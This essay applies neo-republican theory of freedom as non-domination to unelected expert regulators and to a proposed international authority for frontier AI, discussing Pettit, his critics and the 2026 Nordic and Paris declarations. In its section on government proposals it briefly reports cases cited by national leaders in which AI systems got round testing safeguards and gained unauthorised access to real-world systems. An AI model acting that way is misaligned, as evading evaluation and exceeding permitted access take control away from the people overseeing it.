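# The republican objection to unaccountable expert regulators and what it means for an international AI authority

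## What non-domination means and which regulators are in question

Neo-republicanism is a political philosophy that defines freedom as non-domination. People are free in this sense when nobody has arbitrary power over them, even power that its holder uses kindly or never uses. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed it in the late twentieth century from older republican writing, from Cicero in Rome to Machiavelli and the English theorist James Harrington. It is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

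The philosophy is relevant to regulation because elected politicians now hand many decisions to unelected experts, who set interest rates, approve medicines or run elections. In September 2026 a group of national leaders suggested exploring an international institution of experts and officials for the most advanced AI. Some neo-republicans defend expert bodies as a protection against domination, while others think such a body can become another power that the people under it don't control.

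Yang's doctoral thesis on neo-republicanism and bureaucracy, *Taming the Machine* (2024), describes domination as a relation between agents in which one has arbitrary or uncontrolled power to interfere with the other's choices. Storms and illness limit what people can do, but they do not dominate anyone because they are not agents. On this account, a social structure such as a sexist custom does not dominate anyone either, though it may expose some people to domination by others.

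### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose kind master gives no unwelcome orders and lets him live for years much as he pleases. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, this slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts. Roman republicans thought he was not free at all, as Pettit (2024) recounts in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. He does what he likes because the master lets him. The master may change his mind, or die and leave him to a crueller heir, so the slave has good reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. Pettit finds the same relation in a marriage where law or custom gives the husband powers that his wife lacks, and in a job where the employer may fire people at will. Even if the husband or employer wishes he did not have this power, his wife or staff still depend on his goodwill.

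Pettit reaches this view by correcting two earlier ones. Thomas Hobbes held that a man is free when nothing stops him from doing what he wants to do. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that on such a view a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that every option in a choice must be open, including the ones the person does not want. He compared the options to doors, all of which must be open, not only the one a person happens to push. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them when he likes. Even though the doorkeeper has not interfered with anyone, people can walk through only with his permission.

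Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend rival views, reply that the damage a power does to freedom depends on how likely its holder is to use it, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost none of the slave's freedom. This argument has some force for a single choice on a single day. It is less convincing for a whole life under a master, because the master can change the probability of interference and the slave cannot.

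Domination comes in degrees, and Pettit lists the factors it depends on. One is whether the power is lasting, like an employer's, or momentary, like a mugger's. Another is whether its holder can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, or mislead the other person about it. Regulators can do all three, since they can ban a product, fine its maker or publish misleading advice. Perhaps the most important factor for regulators is how much trouble or danger the holder would face for interfering. Officials who would lose their posts for abusing a power dominate people less than officials with the same power and nothing to fear.

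### Private and public domination

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit distinguished two sources of domination. *Dominium* is private domination, by other people or by organisations such as companies and churches. *Imperium* is domination by public power, above all by the state.

The usual remedy for private domination is law. Criminal law restrains the violent, employment law restrains employers, and the rights to divorce and to join a union let the weaker party leave or fight back. But a state strong enough to enforce these laws is also strong enough to dominate everyone under it. An AI regulator would be in the same position. A company that alone decides which models to release, and with which safeguards, may hold private power over people who have never dealt with it. An authority able to stop that company would reduce this power, but would also hold public power over the company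 and, less directly, over everybody who wanted to use the model.

Neo-republicans are not hostile to law as such. Jeremy Bentham wrote that every coercive law takes away some liberty, and anyone who equates freedom with non-interference has to agree, even if they think the loss is justified. Pettit disagrees because he thinks people are made unfree by hindrances that someone else controls. Suppose a man gives a friend his car keys before a party and tells her not to return them until morning, whatever he says later. If he asks for them at midnight and she refuses, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his own instructions.

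Laws are a harder case, since no single citizen gives the state its instructions. Pettit asks that citizens share equally in controlling it, and he proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether they do. If a family loses its garden to a new road and the state does not dominate them, they should have reason to blame bad luck and no reason to suspect a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. They would have that reason if the system answered to them as much as to anybody else. They could vote against the government that approved the road and challenge the route in court, and the planners would have to defend it with reasons that all sides accept as relevant. If the minister could instead move the road on a whim to spare a friend, the family would be dominated even if he happened to put it in the right place.

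### Two definitions of arbitrary power

Pettit has given two accounts of what makes a power arbitrary. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the person who interferes to track the interests and ideas of the person who suffers it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argued that interference dominates when the person who suffers it does not control it. He keeps the later view in the 2024 chapter, where a government avoids dominating people by acting "on terms that the people as a whole lay down and enforce".

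Suppose a national agency licenses AI models, and its officials know the field, take no favours, and refuse a licence only when releasing the model would do people more harm than good. If only their own character makes them act this way, they are kindly masters, and they dominate people under either definition, because the 1997 definition requires that something *force* them to track people's interests.

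A panel of eminent scientists who choose their own successors could supply the force by reviewing every decision and reliably striking down any that fails to serve the people it affects. The agency would then pass the 1997 test, since something other than the officials' own will would hold them to people's interests. But the people affected could not appoint or dismiss anyone, appeal to anyone they had chosen, or change the agency's mandate, which is the written purpose and limits of its power. Under the 2012 definition, the agency and its panel would dominate them because they would control neither.

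| Case | Freedom as non-interference | 1997 definition | 2012 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A master who could interfere but never does | Free | Domination | Domination |
| A regulator that only its officials' good character restrains | Less free with each order | Domination | Domination |
| A regulator that self-appointed reviewers force to serve people's interests | Less free with each order | No domination | Domination |
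| A regulator under the equal control of the people it affects | Less free with each order | No domination, if their control keeps it to their interests | No domination |

The institutions that Pettit recommended in 1997 were closer to his later definition than the example of the panel suggests. Even then, he relied on contestation, the challenging of a decision before someone who can change it, to make officials track people's interests. The definitions still differ in principle. Before anyone can say whether a regulator tracks people's interests, someone has to judge what those interests are, and if the judge is another expert, the people themselves have no part in the judgment. Pettit now defines arbitrary power as power to interfere that the people subject to it do not control. This definition avoids the problem, but it also means that people who control a regulator may use their control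 foolishly and be badly regulated without being dominated.

### Insulated bodies

The regulators in dispute are insulated bodies, meaning unelected expert bodies that the law protects from day-to-day direction by politicians. An independent central bank is the best-known example. Elected politicians, or states acting together, create such a body by delegation. They transfer to it a decision they would otherwise make themselves and set its mandate.

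Pettit calls these bodies "domain-specific authorities", a category that includes courts, statistics bureaus, budget offices, and the officials who oversee elections or set interest rates. He thinks it better to appoint their members than to elect them, since elections would tempt them to please a faction, but only under constraints of transparency and accountability. Yang replies that insulating these bodies undermines non-domination.

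Expertise, independence and lack of accountability can each exist without the others, though arguments about such bodies often conflate them. Scientists in a health ministry have expertise but little independence, because the minister can overrule them. Jurors are independent, because no official may tell them how to vote, but they are not expected to have expertise. An absolute monarch is accountable to nobody and need not have any expertise. A trial judge is an expert whom no minister may instruct, but she is still accountable, because she must give reasons for her rulings and a higher court can overturn them.

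Independence also has to be independence *from* someone. A regulator may be free from ministers' control but easily influenced by the industry it regulates, for example because its staff expect to work there next. The word "independent" in a founding statute usually refers only to independence from politicians.

Accountability is the property that matters most for the republican objection. In the fairly strict sense needed here, officials are accountable when they must explain a decision to someone who can do something about it, for instance by reversing the decision, dismissing them or rewriting their mandate. An annual report that nobody has the power to act on does not meet this standard. Officials can also be accountable to the wrong people. In the example above, the scientists' panel holds the licensing agency to account very effectively, but the public controls neither. A neo-republican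 can therefore accept that regulators should be experts and that ministers should not direct them from day to day. She objects when protecting officials from ministers leaves them beyond the control of everyone under their power.

### What governments have proposed for AI

No insulated global body yet has the power to regulate AI. An official proposal came on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The leaders who signed the Call point to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they make three demands.

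The leaders' first demand is for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. The second is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise. The third, the one that concerns an international authority, is for members of the United Nations to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

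These powers are modest as the leaders word them. A standard binds nobody until a treaty or a national law makes it binding. Verification is more intrusive, since inspectors would need access to companies' models and perhaps their computers, but to "enable" it could mean anything from running inspections to publishing methods for others to use. An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold leaves the states to decide what to do next. The leaders did not ask for a power to halt development, which some draft treaties would add. This matters for the republican question because a body that can only call a meeting has little power to interfere with anyone, far less than one that can order a halt.

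Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, with two leaders from Finland. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The text stayed open to other leaders, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries plus the Commission. By then, the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, had not signed, and neither had the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Some experts in Norway were critical of the appeal. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes the professor Morten Goodwin as saying it has no real power.

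Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of leaders, AI executives and researchers, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

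The main additions Paris makes to the September Call are promises by developers. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including models still in training or in internal use. The signatories jointly agree to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a shared repository. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

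The declaration is more cautious than the Call about international institutions. Its signatories promise to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and those authorities are to oversee compliance. The signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting incidents across borders. They set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA told reporters that the declaration lacks teeth.

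Neo-republicans would object that, although the shutdown mechanism is worth having, the developer operates it, so under the declaration alone the public's protection depends on the developer's willingness to use it. This makes the developer a private counterpart of the kindly master. The declaration does not supply the missing control, though national law may do so in some countries.

As of December 2026, no global body can give AI developers binding orders. The Call and the Paris declaration carry no penalties, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but does not regulate. The rules that developers must obey come from national governments and, for models on its market, from the European Union. An international AI authority with binding powers is still a proposal, so the states that might create one have not yet given up any control over it.

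## The case that expert bodies reduce domination

Defenders of insulated bodies begin with the point that elected politicians have a personal stake in some of the decisions they make. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) applies to politicians the old legal rule that nobody should be judge in their own cause. A governing party that draws the boundaries of electoral districts can pack its opponents' supporters into a few districts and spread its own across many, and so win most of the seats with a minority of the votes. Even politicians who care about the common good want to be re-elected, so nobody can rely on them to draw the boundaries on the merits. Many countries have therefore given the job to independent commissions.

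In republican terms, a governing party that draws electoral boundaries dominates its opponents even if it happens to draw them fairly. Its opponents could try to vote it out, but unfair boundaries would make that harder. Pettit sees similar conflicts of interest in setting interest rates, spending money in marginal seats, sentencing criminals, regulating prostitution and drugs, and deciding where to put roads, prisons and airports.

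This argument depends little on expertise. Ministers could easily hire people who know how to draw electoral boundaries. The commissioners' advantage is that they gain nothing from the result. The argument therefore supports taking a decision away from politicians when their own careers or parties stand to gain from it, but it doesn't support handing technical questions to experts in general. Some decisions about frontier AI probably meet this condition, because a government that hopes its country will host the leading developer has a stake in finding that developer's models safe.

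### Citizens as authors and editors

The obvious reply is that voters can remove politicians but not commissioners. Pettit accepts that this is a serious problem if democracy means that the people as a whole impose their will through elected representatives, because a country then becomes less democratic each time it moves a decision to an appointed board.

He prefers to think of democracy as a way of making government act on public reasons, meaning considerations that people on all sides of a policy debate accept as relevant. These include a policy's effect on general prosperity and the hardship it would cause people who are poor or live in the countryside. A party's own advantage does not count, which is why politicians rarely mention it when they defend a decision.

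A government can fall short of this standard by overlooking a policy that public reasons support. Elections help to prevent this, since rival parties look for ideas that voters will like. A government can also adopt a policy that public reasons do not support, because a majority or a well-connected elite has put its own interests first. Elections protect poorly against this, since the people who benefit may have won the election. Pettit's remedy is contestation, provided that challengers have some prospect of success.

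He calls the combination two-dimensional democracy and compares citizens to authors and editors. Citizens act as authors when they vote together for the representatives who pass laws in their name, and as editors when they challenge a law or decision, alone or in groups. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, finds the same division in the Roman republic, where the consuls led the government but had to win the senate's support and avoid a veto from the tribunes, who spoke for the common people.

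The comparison with editors shows how people might control an official whom they did not elect and never instruct. A newspaper editor controls even the articles she prints unchanged, and shares responsibility for them, because she could have stopped them. Pettit calls this virtual control. Her reporters also leave out things they expect her to cut, which he calls inhibitory control. She exercises what he calls interventional control only when she rejects or rewrites an article.

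Citizens who can take a boundary commission to court may have some control over it even in years when nobody sues, but only if the commissioners expect a good case to win. If their challenges are ignored, citizens have no control, however many they bring.

Under Pettit's later definition, power is arbitrary unless the people who live under it control it, but they do not have to control it by voting. Contestation depends on some unelected bodies to hear complaints, because people would have little reason to trust the politicians whose decision they were challenging. Anyone who wants citizens to be editors therefore has to accept courts, tribunals and ombudsmen that are independent of elected politicians. This leaves open how many other decisions unelected bodies should make.

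### Why more voting may mean less control

It may seem that citizens would have more control if they decided everything by referendum. Pettit thinks they would lose much of their power as editors, and he bases this on a result about majority voting. Suppose three citizens vote on a pesticide:

| | Is the pesticide dangerous? | If it is dangerous, should we ban it? | Should we ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
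| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Anna thinks the pesticide is dangerous but worth the risk. Ben thinks dangerous pesticides should be banned but that this one is safe. Carla wants to ban it because it is dangerous. Each citizen's answers are consistent, yet majorities hold that the pesticide is dangerous, that dangerous pesticides should be banned, and that this one should not be. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that treats all voters and all questions even-handedly can exclude such contradictions for every possible set of consistent opinions.

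A farmworker who wanted to contest the decision would find no reasoning behind it to dispute. A small committee could fall into the same contradiction, but its members could notice it and reconsider, or agree that their answers to the first two questions settle the last. Millions of voters cannot do this. The argument favours any decision-maker that can give a coherent account of its reasons, which could be a well-organised parliament as well as an expert body.

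### How an electoral commission stays under control

The electoral commission is Pettit's clearest example of an insulated body that remains under popular control. Parliament first sets guidelines, such as that districts should have roughly equal populations and follow county lines where possible. Pettit requires all sides of politics to accept these guidelines, which is easier at the start, when nobody knows exactly which party a given boundary will help.

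The commission then draws the map and publishes its reasons. A party that loses seats can compare those reasons with guidelines it has already accepted, so it does not have to trust the commissioners to be honest. Pettit expects poor reasons to cause a public and political outcry, and commissioners who fear one have a motive to stay within the guidelines.

Parliament keeps what Pettit calls hands-off control. It lets the commission decide where each boundary goes, but it can change the guidelines, or take the power back if the commission abuses it. The commissioners therefore have power over every party and voter but cannot use it as they like.

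Parliament lost the power to draw boundaries because its members had a conflict of interest, and they still have one when they decide whether to change the commission's instructions. Pettit does not fully answer this difficulty.

A recent dispute over Britain's Electoral Commission shows how this can go wrong. The commission oversees elections but does not draw the boundaries of parliamentary seats. The Elections Act 2022 gave the government the power to set strategic and policy priorities that shape its work. *The UK Electoral Commission's independence matters* (James, 2022), submitted as evidence to Parliament, argued that this was removing the commission's independence. The Electoral Reform Society's *Why Electoral Commission independence matters* reports that the UK has fallen from 30th to 52nd in international ratings of electoral bodies' autonomy since the Act. The society, a campaign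 group, wants the commission to be accountable to Parliament as a whole rather than to the government.

Parliament did this without breaking any rules, using a power it had kept in reserve. Because one party usually controls the House of Commons at Westminster, control by parliament can become control by the governing party, which has the most to gain from a friendly commission.

Pettit (2025) suggests in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* that changing a country's constitutional framework should ideally take a supermajority that spans conflicting groups, since otherwise one group could capture the framework for its own purposes. A similar rule would protect an electoral commission from the government of the day, but it would also make it harder to rein in a commission that had gone wrong.

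### Appointed officials as representatives

Pettit holds that people can restrain appointed officials. He also treats the appointment of qualified, impartial people to specific offices as one of the ways citizens control government, alongside elections, and has called this meritocratic representation.

An official can represent people without doing what they currently want. A member of parliament represents voters partly by responding to them, because they can replace her. Citizens have decided through a public procedure what a state auditor should look for, and she acts on their behalf by looking for it. If she softened a report because most voters liked the minister concerned, she would represent them worse. Pettit also thinks that inspectorates, citizens' assemblies and independent campaign groups can stand in for the public when they challenge a decision.

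This argument works only if citizens control the procedure and the instructions. Otherwise anyone who did a useful job well, including a kindly master, could claim on that basis to represent the public.

The American legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld defended government agencies on related grounds in *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992), more than a decade before *Depoliticizing Democracy*. He drew on civic republicanism, a school of constitutional thought concerned more with public deliberation about the common good than with domination. He argued that Congress responds too readily to lobbies and passing moods, while federal judges are too remote from ordinary people to know what they value. Agencies fall between the two because their staff are professionals with some distance from politics who still answer to Congress, the president and the courts.

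His example is the closing of military bases. Politicians, experts and the public all agreed that the United States had too many, but Congress could not close any of them, or even agree on how to choose, because too many members feared a closure in their own district. A special commission did order closures, taking account of efficiency, national defence and damage to local economies. As with electoral boundaries, everyone could accept the general principle, but their representatives could not apply it to their own districts.

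Seidenfeld wanted courts to make agencies hear every affected group and explain persuasively how a decision serves the public. If the explanation fails, the court does not substitute its own policy but sends the decision back for the agency to try again. He cites research by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, who found that agencies made no major changes in 60 per cent of the cases that courts returned to them. Some of those agencies may have been right all along and needed only to explain themselves better, but the finding does show that people can win a challenge and end up with much the same decision.

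Congress can also overrule an agency by passing a law. In 1972, road-safety regulators required carmakers to fit either automatic restraints or a device that stopped the car from starting until the driver fastened her seatbelt. Most manufacturers chose the device because it was cheaper, drivers hated it, and Congress scrapped the requirement in 1974. This fits Pettit's description of hands-off control, since Congress stepped in only after the experts had badly misjudged what people would accept. But overruling an agency takes a lot of political effort, and Seidenfeld expects it to happen only when an agency departs drastically from public opinion.

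He also admits that regulators may serve an industry, or impose their own idea of the public interest on everyone else. To prevent this, he relies partly on the president's power to choose agency heads. Because the agencies he defends are only partly insulated from politics, his argument gives less support to a body that no elected government can influence. *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a review of the philosopher Danielle Allen's book on justice and democracy, makes a similar case that regulatory agencies, rather than the legislatures Allen had looked to, should be the main place to put her democratic principles into practice.

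### The danger of weak public authority

Defenders compare appointed bodies with elected politicians, but also with having no effective public authority. A state too weak to enforce its laws leaves people exposed to private domination.

The political theorist Samuel Bagg adds that private power can take over the state. *Fighting Power with Power* (Bagg 2021) defines state capture as the use of public power to serve a private interest or faction at the public's expense. Bagg argues that limiting the state is not enough to prevent capture, because a company or rich elite that keeps growing more powerful will eventually be able to use even a small state for its own purposes. The state also cannot fully withdraw from the economy, since it has to enforce contracts and property rights, and the details of those rules make some people richer and others poorer. Bagg therefore wants agencies that actively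 break up concentrations of private power, for example by limiting the size of banks.

Bagg uses health care to show that less government does not always mean less capture. In his account, the United States built its system around private insurers because the American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, wanted it to. Congress later wrote the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in close consultation with insurers, whose profits then soared. He thinks this reliance on regulated private markets is almost certainly the main reason American health care costs so much more than care in comparable countries. That is a strong claim about a system with many peculiarities, but he needs only the weaker claim that building the system on private companies gave them more chances to shape public policy.

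Bagg's argument only partly supports making experts independent, however. He warns that industry can capture regulators who are independent of politicians, because regulators often depend on companies for technical information and may share the background and outlook of the people they regulate. He prefers simple rules that leave officials little discretion, and he wants public support for groups that challenge an agency's decisions.

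Bagg also proposes oversight juries of randomly selected citizens. An agency would defend a decision before the jury, opponents would argue against it, and the jurors could approve it, reject it or send it for further review. This would give ordinary people a more direct version of the editor's role that Pettit describes. But Bagg does not share Pettit's confidence in popular control. He thinks collective control is too vague an idea to make concentrated power legitimate, and he defends agencies only as less dangerous than the alternatives.

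*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) makes a republican argument of this kind about AI. Its examples include the algorithms that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and executives in another country had to decide whether to block the material. In the United States, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a candidate for mayor, and OpenAI ended the bid by cutting off his access. Hamilton grants that this may have been reasonable, but he objects that a private company removed a possible candidate from a ballot without giving voters a say.

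Hamilton argues that national governments struggle to hold such companies to account because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than legislators can respond. He concludes that people need supranational institutions, like the European Union, to do it.

Some of Hamilton's evidence, however, suggests that national governments can sometimes restrain these companies, or use them, when they want to. Before an important election in Turkey, X's owner, Elon Musk, complied when the country's leaders demanded that the platform censor some posts. The Turkish government had plenty of power over the company in that case, but Turkish citizens had none. Hamilton also mentions that the United States moved to force the sale of TikTok.

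Hamilton's argument is more convincing when applied to people in smaller or poorer countries. A Kenyan whose hospital relies on an AI model from California cannot vote in American elections, and her own government may have little influence over the developer. Hamilton does not discuss frontier models, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so much of the world is in her position.

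This is a good reason to want some public authority over AI companies, perhaps an international one, but it does not show that the authority should be insulated. A ministry under an elected government, or a council of ministers from many countries, might restrain the companies just as well. To justify insulation, defenders have to return to Pettit's argument and show that the governments in charge would have a conflict of interest.

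### Conditions for the defence

Even where politicians do have such a conflict, the defence covers only some insulated bodies. It relies on three conditions, and anyone can check a particular body against them:

- Rival sides have agreed on guidelines that say what the body may decide and on what grounds. A body fails this test if one side wrote its mandate alone, or if the mandate is so vague that it could justify opposite decisions equally well.
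- People can contest its decisions. They can find out what the body decided and why, and they can take a complaint to an independent forum that has the power to change the result. Pettit adds that different groups in society must trust this forum to be impartial. A body fails if the people it affects cannot afford to bring a challenge, or if successful challenges never alter what it does.
- A controller who answers to the people affected can take the power back, and could do so soon enough to matter. A body fails if this right exists only on paper. It also fails if a single faction can use the right to make the body serve its own interests.

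## The objection that an insulated body becomes a new master

The electoral commission is an easy case for Pettit, because the parties agree its guidelines in advance and parliament can take its power back. Critics doubt that many insulated bodies are like it. Some go further and argue that officials become masters precisely because the law protects them from elected politicians. Their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

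1. Power to interfere with people is arbitrary unless those people control it.
2. Citizens control the state mainly through legislation, which their elected representatives pass and can repeal.
3. Insulating a body from elected representatives weakens citizens' control over it.
4. Conclusion: an insulated body can dominate citizens even when it decides well.

According to this argument, a central bank that has kept prices stable for thirty years is still a master, even if a kindly one, if citizens could not have stopped it from doing otherwise.

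Pettit accepts premise 1 because it is his 2012 definition. Anyone who prefers his 1997 definition can reject it, and so can Carter and Kramer, who think the likelihood of interference is what matters.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises, because people with weaker control may still have enough. Pettit (2026) reports in *Domination and Subordination* that modern followers of the Roman view think any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom somewhat. Adding this premise makes the conclusion follow, but also makes it milder, since a body that parliament can restrain with a little effort dominates citizens only a little.

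Pettit disputes the other two premises. He can reply to the claim that citizens control the state mainly through legislation by saying that they are editors as well as authors. Yang answers that these editors mostly check whether officials follow the law, so legislation still sets the standard. That seems right about the electoral commission, whose critics appeal to guidelines that parliament wrote, but it is less true of a constitutional court, where citizens can challenge the legislation itself.

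Pettit answers the claim that insulation weakens control by arguing that control can be hands-off. Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and Political Form*, quotes him as saying that a self-ruling people may often run on "automatic pilot". They are self-ruling because they can contest a decision when they choose and force an amendment.

How far this reply succeeds depends on what counts as control. Under Pettit's definition, which Dzoba sets out in *Guarding Against Imperium*, people control a process only if they have some influence over it and use that influence to push the result in a direction they want. A regulator that reads every letter from the public and then does as it likes gives people at most some influence. The reply therefore succeeds only for bodies that citizens could force to change course.

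Axtmann adds that people with money and education take part in politics more than others do, so citizens are not equally able to contest decisions. This is a problem for Pettit, who requires citizens to share control equally, but it affects parliaments as well. Dzoba thinks Pettit overlooks how much more influence elected legislators have than the citizens who elect them, and wants citizens to have direct means of checking legislators. If citizens already have little control over parliament, they lose less when it delegates a decision.

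### Critics of Pettit's distrust of majorities

Yang's thesis followed two decades of similar criticism. *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), by the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, criticises philosophers who support democracy but dislike how party politics affects independent judgement. She argues that they use deliberation as an antidote to democratic procedures and end up with a negative conception of democracy. Yang cites her for the complaint that Pettit fails to deal with insulated bodies' lack of accountability.

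That complaint is too sweeping if it covers every insulated body, because Pettit requires officials to give reasons to people who can act on them. It is fair when a body's founders gave nobody the power to reverse its decisions or change its mandate.

According to Yang, Richard Bellamy objects in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) that supposedly impartial bodies and procedures are themselves open to dispute. For example, when a central bank raises interest rates to bring down inflation, some people may lose their jobs, and economists cannot show by calculation alone how many job losses a given reduction in inflation is worth.

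Pettit can answer that officials only need to have nothing to gain from the result. That may be enough for boundary commissioners, who work from agreed guidelines. It is a poor answer for a central bank that has to choose between groups, because an official with no personal stake still has to decide whose losses matter more.

According to Yang, John McCormick, another republican theorist, objected in 2004 that Pettit equates democracy with majority rule, in which divided opinions compete for electoral victory. Anyone with so narrow a view of democracy will naturally look to calm and competent officials to protect the public good. McCormick has since proposed a different kind of popular power for the United States, a People's Tribunate of 51 non-wealthy citizens, chosen by lottery, who could veto measures, call referendums and begin impeachments.

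Axtmann finds the same distrust in the older writers whom Pettit admires. Cicero blamed the misfortunes of Athens on ignorant men who sat in the theatre and voted for unwise wars. Harrington wanted a natural aristocracy of wisdom to guide the people, and several drafters of the American constitution complained of too much democracy. The snobbery in this history does not by itself make the argument unsound.

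Axtmann finds more telling reasons in Pettit, besides politicians' self-interest, for taking decisions away from them. For criminal sentencing the reason is public passion, and for prostitution it is a politics of moralism. In both cases politicians may be doing just what their voters want, and Pettit would move the decision because he distrusts what voters want when they are angry or shocked. McCormick's criticism has force in these cases but hardly any against a boundary commission, which protects voters from their representatives.

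### Discretion

Yang makes three arguments against Pettit, and the one about discretion applies to every government department, insulated or not. Discretion is an official's power to use their own judgement within the law. The US Congress told the workplace safety agency, OSHA, to assure every worker safe and healthful conditions "so far as possible", and left officials to work out almost everything else. Legislators can easily order factories to put guards on machines, because the causes and costs of the injuries are obvious. When a worker develops cancer after twenty years in a chemical plant, the cause is uncertain, but somebody still has to decide how much exposure to allow.

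Pettit wrote in 1997 that people's welfare must not depend on the whim of a street-level official. If officials avoid domination only by keeping strictly to the law, they dominate someone whenever they use discretion, which no modern state can do without.

Frank Lovett, a neo-republican who has written with Pettit, replies that discretion is harmless if officials use their expertise only to find the best means to ends that the public controls, and if people can challenge the officials afterwards. Yang doubts that the public can state its ends clearly enough or that anyone can watch officials closely enough.

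Yang borrows an example about the public's ends from the philosopher Joseph Heath. The Canadian city of Edmonton asked 49 randomly selected residents to help guide its budget. They met on six Saturdays, heard briefings from officials and had access to the city's financial projections. One of their recommendations was that the public and private sectors use incentives and disincentives to bring about "a change in thinking". An official could cite that in support of almost any budget. But the example does little to show that laws must be equally vague, because a legislature, unlike an advisory panel, has lawyers and drafting staff and can return to a subject year after year.

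The evidence on oversight is stronger. Congress delegates decisions because it lacks time and knowledge, which also makes it hard for Congress to monitor its agencies. Judges are rarely specialists and tend to defer to officials on technical questions. Citizens often have to rely on officials' own accounts of their work. The people who apply pressure successfully may be the best organised rather than the most numerous. Canada's dairy farmers, for example, have kept a quota system for decades, although it raises the price of milk for everyone else.

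Yang then argues that discretion can protect people from arbitrary treatment, using a case from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. American disability law covers people who have a serious impairment, have a record of one, or are regarded as having one. Inspectors can usually settle the first two conditions from medical records. For the third, they must judge how an employer saw an applicant, and their supervisors can hardly check that judgement. Lawmakers kept the third condition anyway. A stricter rule would be easier to police, but it would exclude people who lose jobs for the same reason as everyone else the law protects.

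This refutes the view that officials avoid domination only by following statutes to the letter, but not Pettit's later definition, because citizens might control discretion by contesting how officials use it. It is also no special reason to object to insulated bodies, since inspectors who work under a minister have discretion too.

### Insulated bodies and the charge of circularity

Yang's argument about insulated bodies starts from a tension in Pettit's scheme. Officials are supposed to carry out the laws that the legislature makes, yet some decide important public questions without it. Other critics whom Yang cites point out that Pettit wants the state to speak with one coherent voice but does not say whose voice prevails when the legislature and an insulated body disagree. Under hands-off control, the body would seem to prevail until the legislature formally changes its mandate.

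It is harder to say which decisions belong with such a body. The usual case for independent central banks assumes that politicians will always be tempted to manipulate interest rates, and that different groups would agree on what a far-sighted policy looks like. Yang, following the political scientist José Fernández-Albertos, asks how detailed this agreement is. If it is loose, central bankers have to fill in the details with their own values, which may not match the public's. A similar argument from temptation would also justify taking taxes and public spending away from politicians, though elected governments have mostly kept control of both. The argument therefore needs a limit, and the obvious candidate is to delegate only decisions for which there are agreed guidelines, as Pettit requires for the electoral commission.

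Pettit says that these bodies should be "forced to be impartial", and Yang finds two ways of forcing them in Pettit's work. One is the deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens studies and discusses a question before giving an opinion. Officials could use it to learn what an informed public thinks without having to listen to lobbyists. Yang objects that a poll cannot compel anyone. This is correct on Pettit's own definition of control, because the participants may have influence but cannot impose a direction.

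Yang adds that if polls did keep officials attentive to the public, they could do the same for politicians, and nobody would need the insulated body. This argument is less convincing. Polls supply information, but a governing party draws unfair boundaries because it wants to win, not because it lacks information.

The other way is contestation, which can compel officials to answer for a decision. Yang argues that Pettit's account of it is circular. Pettit wants insulated bodies to handle much of the contestation themselves, by consulting people on proposed laws and hearing complaints about existing ones. These bodies therefore help decide which complaints count as reasonable and influence how the public sees an issue. If people can restrain insulated bodies only through procedures that those bodies run, it is hard to see how the procedures could provide thorough scrutiny.

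The charge that an insulated body becomes a new master would be decisive against a regulator that heard appeals against its own decisions. Pettit's rule that nobody should be judge in their own cause forbids that arrangement, and he applies the rule to judges as much as to politicians. An ombudsman who investigates a licensing agency does not issue licences and gains nothing by defending the agency. Yang treats insulated bodies as a single group with a common interest, so the charge in this simple form fails wherever one body makes decisions and a separate one hears complaints about them.

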